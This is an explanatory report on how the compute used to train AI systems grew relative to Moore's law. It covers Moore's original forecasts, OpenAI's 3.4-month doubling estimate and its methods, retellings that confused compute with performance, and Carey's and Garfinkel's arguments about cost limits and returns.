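# AI progress and Moore's law: how fast computing for AI has grown and how to measure it

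## What Moore's law says and how growth in computing is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Since about 2012, the computation used to train the largest neural networks has grown much faster. The best-known estimate, which the AI company OpenAI published in 2018, is a doubling time of 3.4 months. People often shorten the comparison to "AI is outpacing Moore's law".

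How fast computing for AI has grown depends on what one counts. A company can put ten times as much computation into a model by using faster chips, using more of them, or running them for longer. It can also get a better model from the same amount of computation by finding a better training method. Moore's law concerns only the chips, and strictly speaking it describes the number of transistors on them, not their speed.

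Neural networks belong to connectionism, the approach to AI in which a network of many simple units learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Frank Rosenblatt built a learning network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, around the time the first integrated circuits appeared. In this report, "the connectionist era" means only the period since about 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field turned to neural networks.

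### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits (whole circuits on one piece of silicon), when a trade magazine asked him to forecast the next ten years of the components business. He based his forecast, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), on the cost per component. A simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it carries, so each extra component lowers the cost per component. Past a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he extended the trend for a decade, to 65,000 components in 1975.

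Moore had only five data points, the earliest a single transistor from 1959 and the latest a laboratory device with about 60 components, but he was not aiming for precision. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) called the law "really about economics" and recalled that he had mainly wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, estimated in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had allowed components to be packed about 32 times more densely, which together gave a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", much of which consisted of eliminating wasted space. The newest memory chips, charge-coupled devices, had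 almost no wasted space left to remove, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. Those memories failed commercially because radiation from their own packaging corrupted the data, and the slowdown came at once.

Moore had also changed what he counted. In 1965 he used the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component; by 1975, according to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, he used the number on the most complex chips in existence. The points on his graph were not a representative sample of chips either. Mollick (2006) noticed that the 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore later explained that hardly any products from those years came close to the limit of what factories could make. Leaving them out is defensible in a graph of the frontier, but including them would make the graph look much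 less regular. The factor of 100 attributed to cleverness is even less reliable, because it is what is left after the other factors are accounted for and it assumes a chip with about 64,000 components. Tuomi points out that the device Moore cited is near 32,000 on Moore's own graph, which would reduce the factor to 50.

Intel's *Press Kit* now defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". From here on, "Moore's law" means this doubling in transistor count.

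### Transistors, speed and price

The 18-month doubling period often attributed to Moore came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, as Moore (2003) explained in *Keynote Transcript*. "I never said 18 months," Moore told Gibbs (1997) in *Gordon E. Moore*. House's figure referred to processor performance, which he expected to rise a little faster than the number of components. By Moore's own figures, the performance of Intel's processors had grown about 50 percent a year since 1971, doubling about every 20 months.

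Tuomi traces how, by the 1990s, Moore's law had also come to mean that the price of computing power halves every 18 months. The name therefore covers transistors per chip, processor speed, and price-performance, which is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys after adjustment for inflation. These measures need not move together. Confusion about the law also appeared in physics journals. *More on Moore's Law* (Brenner, 2001) identifies a published chart whose line doubled every 26 months, although its caption implied 18.

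A few months' difference in doubling time has a large effect over ten years. A quantity that doubles every 12 months grows about 1,000-fold, one that doubles every 18 months about 100-fold, and one that doubles every 24 months 32-fold. Tuomi compared doubling times with the transistor counts of Intel's processors, which rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced roughly 1.5 billion transistors by 2000, while doubling every 24 months would have produced only about 10 million more than the actual count.

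For some thirty years, though, the three quantities did rise together, for a physical reason. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how a transistor behaves as it shrinks. The power that a switching transistor draws is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the switching frequency. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor k, capacitance falls by k, V² falls by k², and the transistor can switch k times faster, so the power per transistor falls by k². Its area also falls by k². The same piece of silicon can therefore hold k² times as many transistors, each k times faster, and give off no more heat. With k at 1.4, a chip has twice the transistors at 1.4 times the speed for the same power. Engineers call this Dennard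 scaling. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) explains that without it, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt.

In the early 2000s, once transistors had shrunk below 100 nanometres, electrons began to leak through transistors that were supposed to be off, and engineers had to stop making large cuts in the voltage, according to the lithography specialist Chris Mack's 2015 article in IEEE Spectrum, *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. With V fixed, the power per transistor no longer falls, so fitting k² times as many transistors into the same area multiplies the heat from that area by k². Power became the key constraint, according to the computer architect Hennessy (2020), and single processors stopped getting rapidly faster. Chipmakers kept adding transistors but used them for multiple processor cores on each chip.

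Transistor prices also stopped keeping pace with density, though more gradually. In the decade to 2015, by Mack's figures in IEEE Spectrum, the area of a transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year while the cost of making each unit of silicon area rose by about 10 percent a year. Together, these rates reduce the cost of a transistor by 17.5 percent a year (0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825). At those rates, the number of transistors per unit of area doubles every 29 months, but the cost of each one takes 43 months to halve.

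### Operations and doubling times

AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final training run of one model. It excludes the compute used for earlier experiments and for running the model once people start using it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips for 100 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute is 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using 2,000 of the same chips would double the training compute.

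To compare growth rates, researchers usually turn them into doubling times. If a quantity grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it has grown by g^t. Setting g^t equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / ln g, and multiplying by 12 gives the doubling time T in months:

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

| Growth factor per year (g) | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
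|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 24 months | 5.6-fold |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 243-fold |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 3,125-fold |
| 11.5 | 3.4 months | about 201,000-fold |

The top row is Moore's law and the bottom row is OpenAI's rate. Doubling times can mislead because, when growth is fast, a small difference in doubling time means a large difference in growth. The doubling times in the bottom two rows differ by less than two months, but after five years the faster quantity has grown 64 times as much as the slower one.

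### Fitting a straight line to the logarithm

Real models do not arrive on a smooth curve, so a growth rate has to come from a statistical fit. If training compute C grows by a constant factor g each year from a starting value C₀, then C = C₀ × g^t, and

$$\log_{10} C = \log_{10} C_0 + t \times \log_{10} g$$

This is the equation of a straight line in t. The analyst plots each model's date against the logarithm of its training compute and looks for the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. With y for the logarithm of compute, and bars for averages, the slope of that line is

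$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i - \bar{t})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum (t_i - \bar{t})^2}$$

The slope b is in powers of ten per year, so the annual growth factor is g = 10^b. A slope of 0.7 means compute multiplies by about 5 each year. Distances on a logarithmic scale are ratios, so a model with ten times the compute of the trend affects the fitted line as much as a model with a tenth of it. Without the logarithm, the few largest models would almost entirely determine the fit.

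To interpret a fitted slope, readers need to know which logarithm was used and whether the slope has been converted to a growth rate. Mollick fitted a curve to the transistor density of 43 memory chips and reported an improvement of 31 percent a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". By the formula, growth of 31 percent a year gives a doubling time of 31 months. Mollick's two figures nearly agree if 0.31 was the slope of the natural logarithm, because ln 2 / 0.31 years is about 27 months, but that slope corresponds to growth of 36 percent a year.

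The fitted slope is an estimate, and a different sample of models would have given a slightly different one. Analysts express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they drew many samples and calculated a 95 percent interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true slope. The interval's width depends on the standard error of the slope, which is the typical distance of the points from the line divided by the square root of Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². The interval is narrower when there are more models, less scatter or a longer span of years. Spreading the same number of models over twice as many years halves its width.

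For example, a slope of 0.70 with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 0.80 gives a growth factor of about 5 a year, with a range of 4.0 to 6.3. The doubling time is 5.2 months, with a range of 4.5 to 6.0. The upper end of the slope interval gives the lower end of the doubling-time range, because a steeper slope means faster doubling.

The confidence interval assumes that the growth rate is constant and that the points scatter around the trend independently and at random. It doesn't account for a poor choice of models or a change in the growth rate. For Moore's law, a single line fitted to Intel's processors would still give a slope and a confidence interval, but it wouldn't show how the rate changed. When Tuomi fitted separate lines to successive groups of those processors, the transistor count doubled every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the introduction of the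 80386 family, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

### Splitting growth into factors

Growth in training compute has to come from more money or from cheaper operations:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{operations per dollar}$$

Operations per dollar is closely related to price-performance, which is speed per dollar, but it also depends on how long and how heavily the hardware is used. For example, a $20,000 chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that runs for three years at 40 percent of that speed performs about 3.8 × 10²² operations over its life, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity. Keeping the same chip busier raises its operations per dollar but doesn't change its price-performance.

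Better methods enter through a second equation:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a base year. If a task needed 100 units of compute in the base year and needs 25 now, efficiency has risen 4-fold, and a given amount of training compute today is equivalent to four times as much in the base year.

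The growth factors multiply because the quantities themselves multiply. In an invented example, spending grows 4-fold a year and operations per dollar grow 1.5-fold, so training compute grows 6-fold. If efficiency also doubles every year, effective compute grows 12-fold. Adding percentages gives the wrong answer. Spending rises 300 percent and operations per dollar rise 50 percent, which add up to 350 percent, but training compute rises 500 percent.

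The logarithms of the growth factors add, which gives a fair way to divide the growth in training compute between spending and operations per dollar. In this example, ln(4 × 1.5) = ln 4 + ln 1.5, or 1.39 + 0.41 = 1.79. Spending accounts for 1.39 of the 1.79, or 77 percent of the growth, and operations per dollar for the other 23 percent. The reciprocals of the doubling times also add. Spending doubles every 6 months and operations per dollar every 20.5 months, and 1/6 + 1/20.5 = 1/4.6, so training compute doubles every 4.6 months.

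Moore did the same kind of calculation in 1975. His factors of 20, 32 and 100 equal 4.3, 5 and 6.6 doublings, or about 16 doublings in 16 years. Cleverness, the factor of 100, accounted for about 42 percent of them. Without it, 9.3 doublings remain, one every 21 months. Moore later explained that he had rounded the share from cleverness up to half for simplicity, which gave his forecast of a doubling every two years.

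Both equations hold by definition, so they do not explain why anything grew. Their terms can also affect one another. A company may spend more on computation because each operation has become cheaper, and in that case some of the growth attributed to spending would not have happened without better chips.

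## Training compute outgrows Moore's law, 1959 to 2019

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute of 15 neural networks. They plotted the estimates on a logarithmic scale against publication date, and the line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months. The earliest network was AlexNet, which won the image-recognition contest of 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used the most compute, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

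Amodei and Hernandez believed that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and they chose to measure compute because it is the easiest of the three to count. They tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because they thought it was "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". They did not test that expectation, and their chart does not show how well any of the systems performed.

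### Two ways to estimate training compute

Research papers at the time rarely stated how much compute training a model had taken, so Amodei and Hernandez had to work it out. They measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total.

Their preferred method was to count the operations. During training, a network processes each example in a forward pass, which produces an answer, and then in a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each connection. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the two together take three times as many as the forward pass alone. Most of the operations come in pairs, a multiplication followed by an addition, and each pair counts as 2 FLOP. The formula is therefore

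$$\text{training compute} = \text{pairs per forward pass} \times 2 \times 3 \times \text{examples} \times \text{passes through the data}$$

AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion pairs for one image, and its creators trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the whole set 90 times:

$$0.75 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.2 \times 10^6 \times 90 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

Amodei and Hernandez give 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The small gap probably comes from rounding in the inputs they printed.

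Where a paper left out the details of the network, they started from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{top speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip actually reaches, since it spends part of its time waiting for data. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33 percent for graphics chips, based on their own experience. AlexNet's creators reported five to six days of training on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. AlexNet's training compute was therefore 2 × 5.5 × 0.00158 × 0.33, or about 0.0057 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez give 0.0058 because they rounded at a different step.

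They published both estimates for four other systems as well:

| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chips and time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing networks | 22 | 31 |

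In every row, the larger estimate is less than one and a half times the smaller. The agreement depends partly on judgement, though. For Deep Speech 2 they assumed a utilisation of 50 percent. Their usual 33 percent would have given about 0.16, roughly half the figure they got by counting.

"AI and Compute" aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two to three, but some are less certain. The estimate for Google's translation system starts from the training time of a research version. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times the compute. "AI and Compute" therefore multiplied by about 32, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This step alone could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The figure for Neural Architecture Search covers 12,800 candidate networks that a program trained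 to find a good design, so it measures the compute for a whole search, not for one model.

Errors of this size make little difference to the doubling time because the total growth was large. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is 320,000 to 345,000 times the compute used for AlexNet, depending on which AlexNet estimate is used, or a little over 18 doublings. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later, so compute doubled every 3.3 months. If the estimate for one of the systems were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would still fall between 3.1 and 3.6 months.

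The choice of systems is a more serious weakness. Amodei and Hernandez included a system if it was fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for its time and came with enough published detail for an estimate. The second condition excludes systems that used little compute, even influential ones. Their appendix lists important work that needed very little, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than VGG used some years earlier and about one 20,000th of AlphaGo Zero's total. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger and less selective sample and found a doubling time of about six months.

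### Why compute grew after 2012

Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth partly to better chips. Graphics chips, and later Google's own AI chips (TPUs), performed more operations per second for the same price. The main cause they gave, however, was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

The obvious way to train one model on many chips is to give each chip a different share of the training examples and then combine the results, but beyond a certain number of chips, each extra one helps less. OpenAI found that most of the systems ran on one to eight graphics chips from 2012 to 2014, and that the large ones ran on 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 and 2017, several techniques raised the limit. Researchers learned to train on very large batches of examples at once. Architecture search could use hundreds of chips because each candidate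 network trains separately. In expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, many copies of a program can play games at the same time to produce training examples for the network.

The published inputs let readers check the explanation for one pair of systems. AlexNet trained on 2 chips for 5.5 days, and Neural Architecture Search ran on 800 chips for 28 days.

| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Growth |
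|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 400-fold |
| Top speed per chip (10¹² FLOP/s) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7-fold |
| Days | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1-fold |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 0.0058 | 31 | about 5,400-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for 70 percent of the growth, the longer run for 19 percent and the speed of each chip for 11 percent. Moore's law directly concerns only chip speed. Two systems, one of them the search over 12,800 networks, can't establish the split for the whole period, but the result is consistent with what Amodei and Hernandez wrote. They expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

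### The older systems

In November 2019 OpenAI added a second chart, which went back to 1959. Sevilla and colleagues credit it to Girish Sastry and others and count 10 older papers behind it, though it labels 11 systems from before AlexNet. The earliest of these systems is Rosenblatt's perceptron. Later ones include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. The training compute of these systems doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI used this evidence to divide the history into two eras at AlexNet.

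The older estimates are much rougher. Computers varied more in design and many papers omitted hardware details, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Over such a long period, even a tenfold error changes the doubling time by only a few months. Doubling every two years from 1959 to 2012 makes 26.5 doublings, and a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. If the estimate for the perceptron were ten times too high or too low, the doubling time calculated from the endpoints would shift from 24 months to 21 or 27. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 21 months from 19 systems that predate 2010.

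It is less clear that growth was steady. OpenAI's chart shows no systems between the perceptron and NETtalk, which dates from the mid-1980s, so the first quarter-century of the two-year doubling trend rests on the perceptron alone.

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip and doesn't determine how much compute researchers use. The simplest explanation for why early systems followed it is that budgets stayed roughly constant. On a fixed budget, compute grows as fast as computing gets cheaper, and for much of this period prices fell as transistor counts rose. OpenAI offered a cautious version of this explanation, citing limits on the compute researchers could get and their willingness to spend on larger experiments.

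However, OpenAI also referred readers to an essay that makes the answer harder to accept. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI research had "marked time" for thirty years. By his figures, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). They stayed there because the budget for each machine fell about as fast as computing became cheaper. In *Power and Presence*, a book chapter from the same year, Moravec described AI researchers using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade.

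Moravec and OpenAI can both be right, because MIPS measure speed, while training compute is a total amount of computation. Doubling every two years for thirty years is a 33,000-fold increase. On a machine of constant speed, a researcher could achieve that increase only by running the program 33,000 times as long, for instance three weeks instead of one minute. Such a long run is possible, and Moravec noted that by the mid-1980s many researchers had a workstation to themselves and no longer had to wait their turn on a shared machine. The two sources also cover different programs. Moravec described AI research in general, much of which involved no training. OpenAI looked only at systems that learn, so it left out, for example, the expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) that attracted heavy investment at the time.

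Still, constant budgets are at best a rough description. According to Moravec, the computing power available to individual AI programs doubled every year after 1990 and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. That growth was much faster than doubling every two years, and it came long before AlexNet. A stall followed by a catch-up would give much the same average as steady growth, and 10 or 11 systems, with only one from before the 1980s, are too few to distinguish the two patterns.

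### Eighteen months or two years

OpenAI's 2018 post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law, and added that doubling every 18 months would have produced only 12-fold growth. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), a page dated the day after the post appeared, preserves the original sentence. OpenAI had changed the figures to 3.4 months, two years and 7-fold by 10 November 2019, when Tech Update Reach (2019) quoted the new wording.

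Both changes were improvements. The original chart's caption, which AI Impacts also copied, gave a fitted doubling time of 3.43 months, which rounds to 3.4. The 18-month figure was Dave House's for processor performance, not Moore's for transistors.

The arithmetic is nearly right. Over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, an 18-month doubling gives

$$2^{61/18} \approx 10.5$$

and a two-year doubling gives

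$$2^{61/24} \approx 5.8$$

At the rate of Moore's law, 7-fold growth takes 67 months, almost exactly the time from AlexNet to the blog post. The 300,000-fold rise happened in a shorter period, over which Moore's law would have produced about 6-fold growth. The difference between 6 and 7 is negligible compared with 300,000.

Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that compute was doubling at more than seven times the previous rate (reproduced in Low, 2019, *Why Computing Power To Train AI Is Growing Faster Than Ever*). Her figure is also correct, but it is a ratio of doubling times (24 months divided by 3.4 months is 7.1), whereas OpenAI's 7 is the factor by which compute would have grown since 2012 under Moore's law.

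The corrected sentence still compares a single chip with a whole training run, and a company could have increased a run's compute a hundredfold even if chips had never improved. The two rates show that AI developers did more than wait for better chips, but not that chips for AI improved 50,000 times as much as other chips, which dividing 300,000 by 6 might suggest.

### From compute to "AI performance"

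In December 2019, Perrault, Shoham and colleagues wrote in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, that before 2012 "AI results closely tracked Moore's Law, with compute doubling every two years", and that after 2012 compute had doubled every 3.4 months. Most people who repeated the claim had read it in a summary like this one.

The word "results" came from OpenAI's addendum, which described the years to 2012 as an era of "results that roughly track Moore's law". Both OpenAI and Perrault and colleagues used the word for the systems on the chart, but the compute used to produce those systems is what tracked Moore's law. Perrault and colleagues mentioned compute in the same sentence, so a careful reader could work this out. But they listed the finding under "Technical Performance", next to test scores, and most people take a result to be something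 a system achieves.

Within two weeks of the report's release on 11 December the subject of the sentence had begun to change:

- On 15 December Klein (2019), in *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound Growth*, put the finding under the heading "Outpacing Moore's Law" and wrote that "AI computational power" was accelerating faster than processors. The subject is still compute, although a reader could easily take it to mean the power of AI chips.
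- A day later a personal blog carried the headline *AI Performance Now Exceeds Moore's Law Rates* (2019), and its first sentence had "artificial intelligence improvement" tracking Moore's law before 2012.
- By 23 December Security Solutions Today's *Stanford University Finds That AI Is Outpacing Moore’s Law* (2019) had "the speed of artificial intelligence" outpacing it.

In March 2020 the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger wrote, in a summary of the AI Index, that AI performance had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months since, "advancing by more than 300,000x". The numbers are OpenAI's, but OpenAI had measured training compute, not performance.

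The unsupported step is treating growth in the compute that went into the systems as growth in their performance. Justifying it would require a scale on which performance can double, and evidence that performance on that scale rises in proportion to compute. Amodei and Hernandez had neither. They wrote that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but a predictable gain can be small. If every tenfold increase in compute removed a fifth of a system's errors, the gain would be predictable, but performance would grow far more slowly than compute.

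In the AI Index's figures for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest that AlexNet won, the error rate fell from 28 percent in 2010 to less than 3 percent in 2016. If halving the error rate counts as doubling performance, performance doubled about every 22 months, which is close to Moore's law. Accuracy rose from 72 percent to just over 97 percent over the same period, so by that measure performance did not double even once, and it could not have, because accuracy stops at 100 percent. Neither measure is the correct one, but performance did not double every 3.4 months by either, which would have meant 14 doublings in the four years after 2012.

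Fast growth in compute can even be a reason to expect less progress in AI. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might be near. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel replied that the same data support a pessimistic reading. People had already seen how much AI had improved since 2012, so if they learned that the improvement had taken far more compute than they thought, they should conclude that each unit of compute had produced less progress. Garfinkel observed that people usually treat rapidly rising research inputs in other fields as a warning sign. His argument doesn't establish that returns were low, because nobody had measured them. It does depend on separating compute from performance, which the retellings had treated as the same thing.

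Wladawsky-Berger also changed the explanation, attributing the growth largely to AI accelerators, which are chips designed for this kind of work. Amodei and Hernandez had ranked those second, behind the use of more chips and the willingness to pay for them. The two changes reinforce each other, because once the claim is that AI performance has outpaced a law about chips, better chips look like the natural explanation and the larger budgets are overlooked.

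Discover Magazine's *AI Machines Have Beaten Moore's Law Over the Last Decade* made the same substitution with other data, presenting a study of training compute by Sevilla and colleagues as a measurement of the performance of AI systems.

Other retellings still described growth in compute but left out the period it covered. The newest systems on OpenAI's 2018 chart are from late 2017. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed Hernandez, reports his finding that the compute used in the largest training runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017. CryptoSlate's *AI growth outpaces Moore’s Law, soaring beyond traditional limits* says that compute has doubled every 3.4 months "since 2012", with no end date, and then that AI has advanced about 100,000-fold within a decade. Doubling every 3.4 months for ten years would be a 42-billion-fold increase. Compute kept growing after 2017, but more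 slowly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models.

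## The objection that the growth was bought, from 2018

Two months after OpenAI published its chart, Ryan Carey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He accepted the doubling time, which OpenAI then gave as 3.5 months, but computation was getting cheaper far too slowly to explain such fast growth. The growth came mostly from developers spending more, and no developer can increase its budget tenfold a year for long.

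### How long the money could last

Doubling every 3.5 months means growing tenfold every 0.97 years. By Carey's figures, computation had become ten times cheaper every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but more recently only every 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey then estimated a starting cost of $10 million for the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million, though other projects used it too. Renting the chips for the final run at Google's public prices would also have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, then allowed for trial runs.

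He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google. He put the US government's limit at $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, about what the Manhattan Project cost relative to the economy of its day. Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, and going to $200 billion takes 4.3.

There is a slip in Carey's third footnote, where he combines the growth in compute with the fall in price. Growth rates subtract, but years per tenfold rise do not. If compute rises tenfold every T₁ years and the price of an operation falls tenfold every T₂ years, the cost rises tenfold every

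$$T = \frac{1}{1/T_1 - 1/T_2}$$

years. Carey put T₁ where 1/T₁ belongs. It hardly matters here, because T₁ is 0.97 and a number that close to 1 is nearly equal to its reciprocal. Had compute been growing tenfold every two years, with prices falling tenfold every four, his formula would have had costs rising tenfold every seven months instead of every four years.

| | Carey's figures | Corrected |
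|---|---|---|
| Time for the cost to rise tenfold | 1.13 to 1.39 years | 1.05 to 1.28 years |
| Time to reach $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| Time to reach $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| The same, if new hardware is also 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 years | 7.7 to 9.3 years |

The correction makes every date slightly earlier but doesn't change the conclusion. Counting from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, the trend reaches the private ceiling between spring 2021 and the start of 2022, and the state ceiling about a year later. The inputs are rough, but costs rise so fast that errors in them make little difference. If AlphaGo Zero actually cost $3 million, or if a company could spend $60 billion, the trend would last only about half a year longer.

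As a first estimate from the same figures, cheaper computation accounts for between 8 and 24 percent of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale, and developers' increased spending accounts for the rest.

Amodei and Hernandez anticipated the problem, but they pointed out in OpenAI's post that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". At the corrected rate, however, the cost of an experiment would grow from $10 million to $1 trillion in only 5.3 to 6.4 years. The whole world's hardware budget would therefore have kept the trend going for less than a year longer than the US government could.

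### Lower returns, or a threshold ahead

Garfinkel, Carey's colleague at the institute, combined this limit with his own argument that faster growth in compute meant lower returns on it. If compute for AI had only kept pace with Moore's law since AlexNet, it would have doubled between three and four times by 2018. OpenAI's chart has about 18 doublings, so if compute produced all of AI's progress, each doubling produced roughly a fifth as much as the Moore's law figure would imply. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as prices fell. Progress would then slow to between a quarter and a twelfth of its old pace, assuming each doubling still produced the same amount. Garfinkel gave no numbers, but he expected progress to slow "pretty soon", barring major changes, and people to be underwhelmed by how far AI had got.

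He cited drug research as a precedent. Spending on it has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs each year has stayed about the same, a pattern the pharmaceutical industry calls "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards). He also cited work on chipmaking, which seems to me to support pessimism less well, because transistor counts kept doubling for decades even as research costs rose.

*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Anyone who learns that compute was higher than they thought must then either lower their opinion of the algorithms or raise their opinion of the capability. Garfinkel argues for the first adjustment, assuming that people already knew how capable the systems were. The reply accepts that adjustment as the default but leaves some room for the second, more optimistic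 one, because people probably didn't know this precisely.

Garfinkel himself considered a better objection, that abilities might not rise smoothly with compute and that a system might instead become broadly capable once it has about as much computation as a human brain. Low returns so far would then be weak evidence about what happens at that threshold. Anyone making this argument would have to estimate the threshold from independent evidence, show that compute will reach it before the money runs out, and show that enough compute is nearly all that is missing. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. Even if someone did, he thought, OpenAI's data would mostly bring the expected date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five, without making the threshold much more likely to exist.

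The first difficulty is estimating the threshold. Carey used estimates of the speed needed to simulate a brain, collected by the research group AI Impacts. They run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. He multiplied them by eighteen years, the length of a childhood. AlphaGo Zero had already used more computation than the lowest result, and no budget could reach the highest. The median comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the trend would have reached in 2021. *On AI and Compute* preferred a brain speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, on the grounds that simulating a brain's physics takes far more computation than the brain's thinking does, and expected a project on that scale by 2024 even if growth slowed.

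Compute has since passed both marks. Eighteen years at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI counts the original GPT-4, from March 2023, among the models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed Carey's median in September 2026, by Our World in Data's estimate. At its launch Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This is hardly the underwhelming outcome that Garfinkel expected, but it is weak evidence for a threshold, because the estimates span more than eleven powers of ten and some estimate would have matched almost any year.

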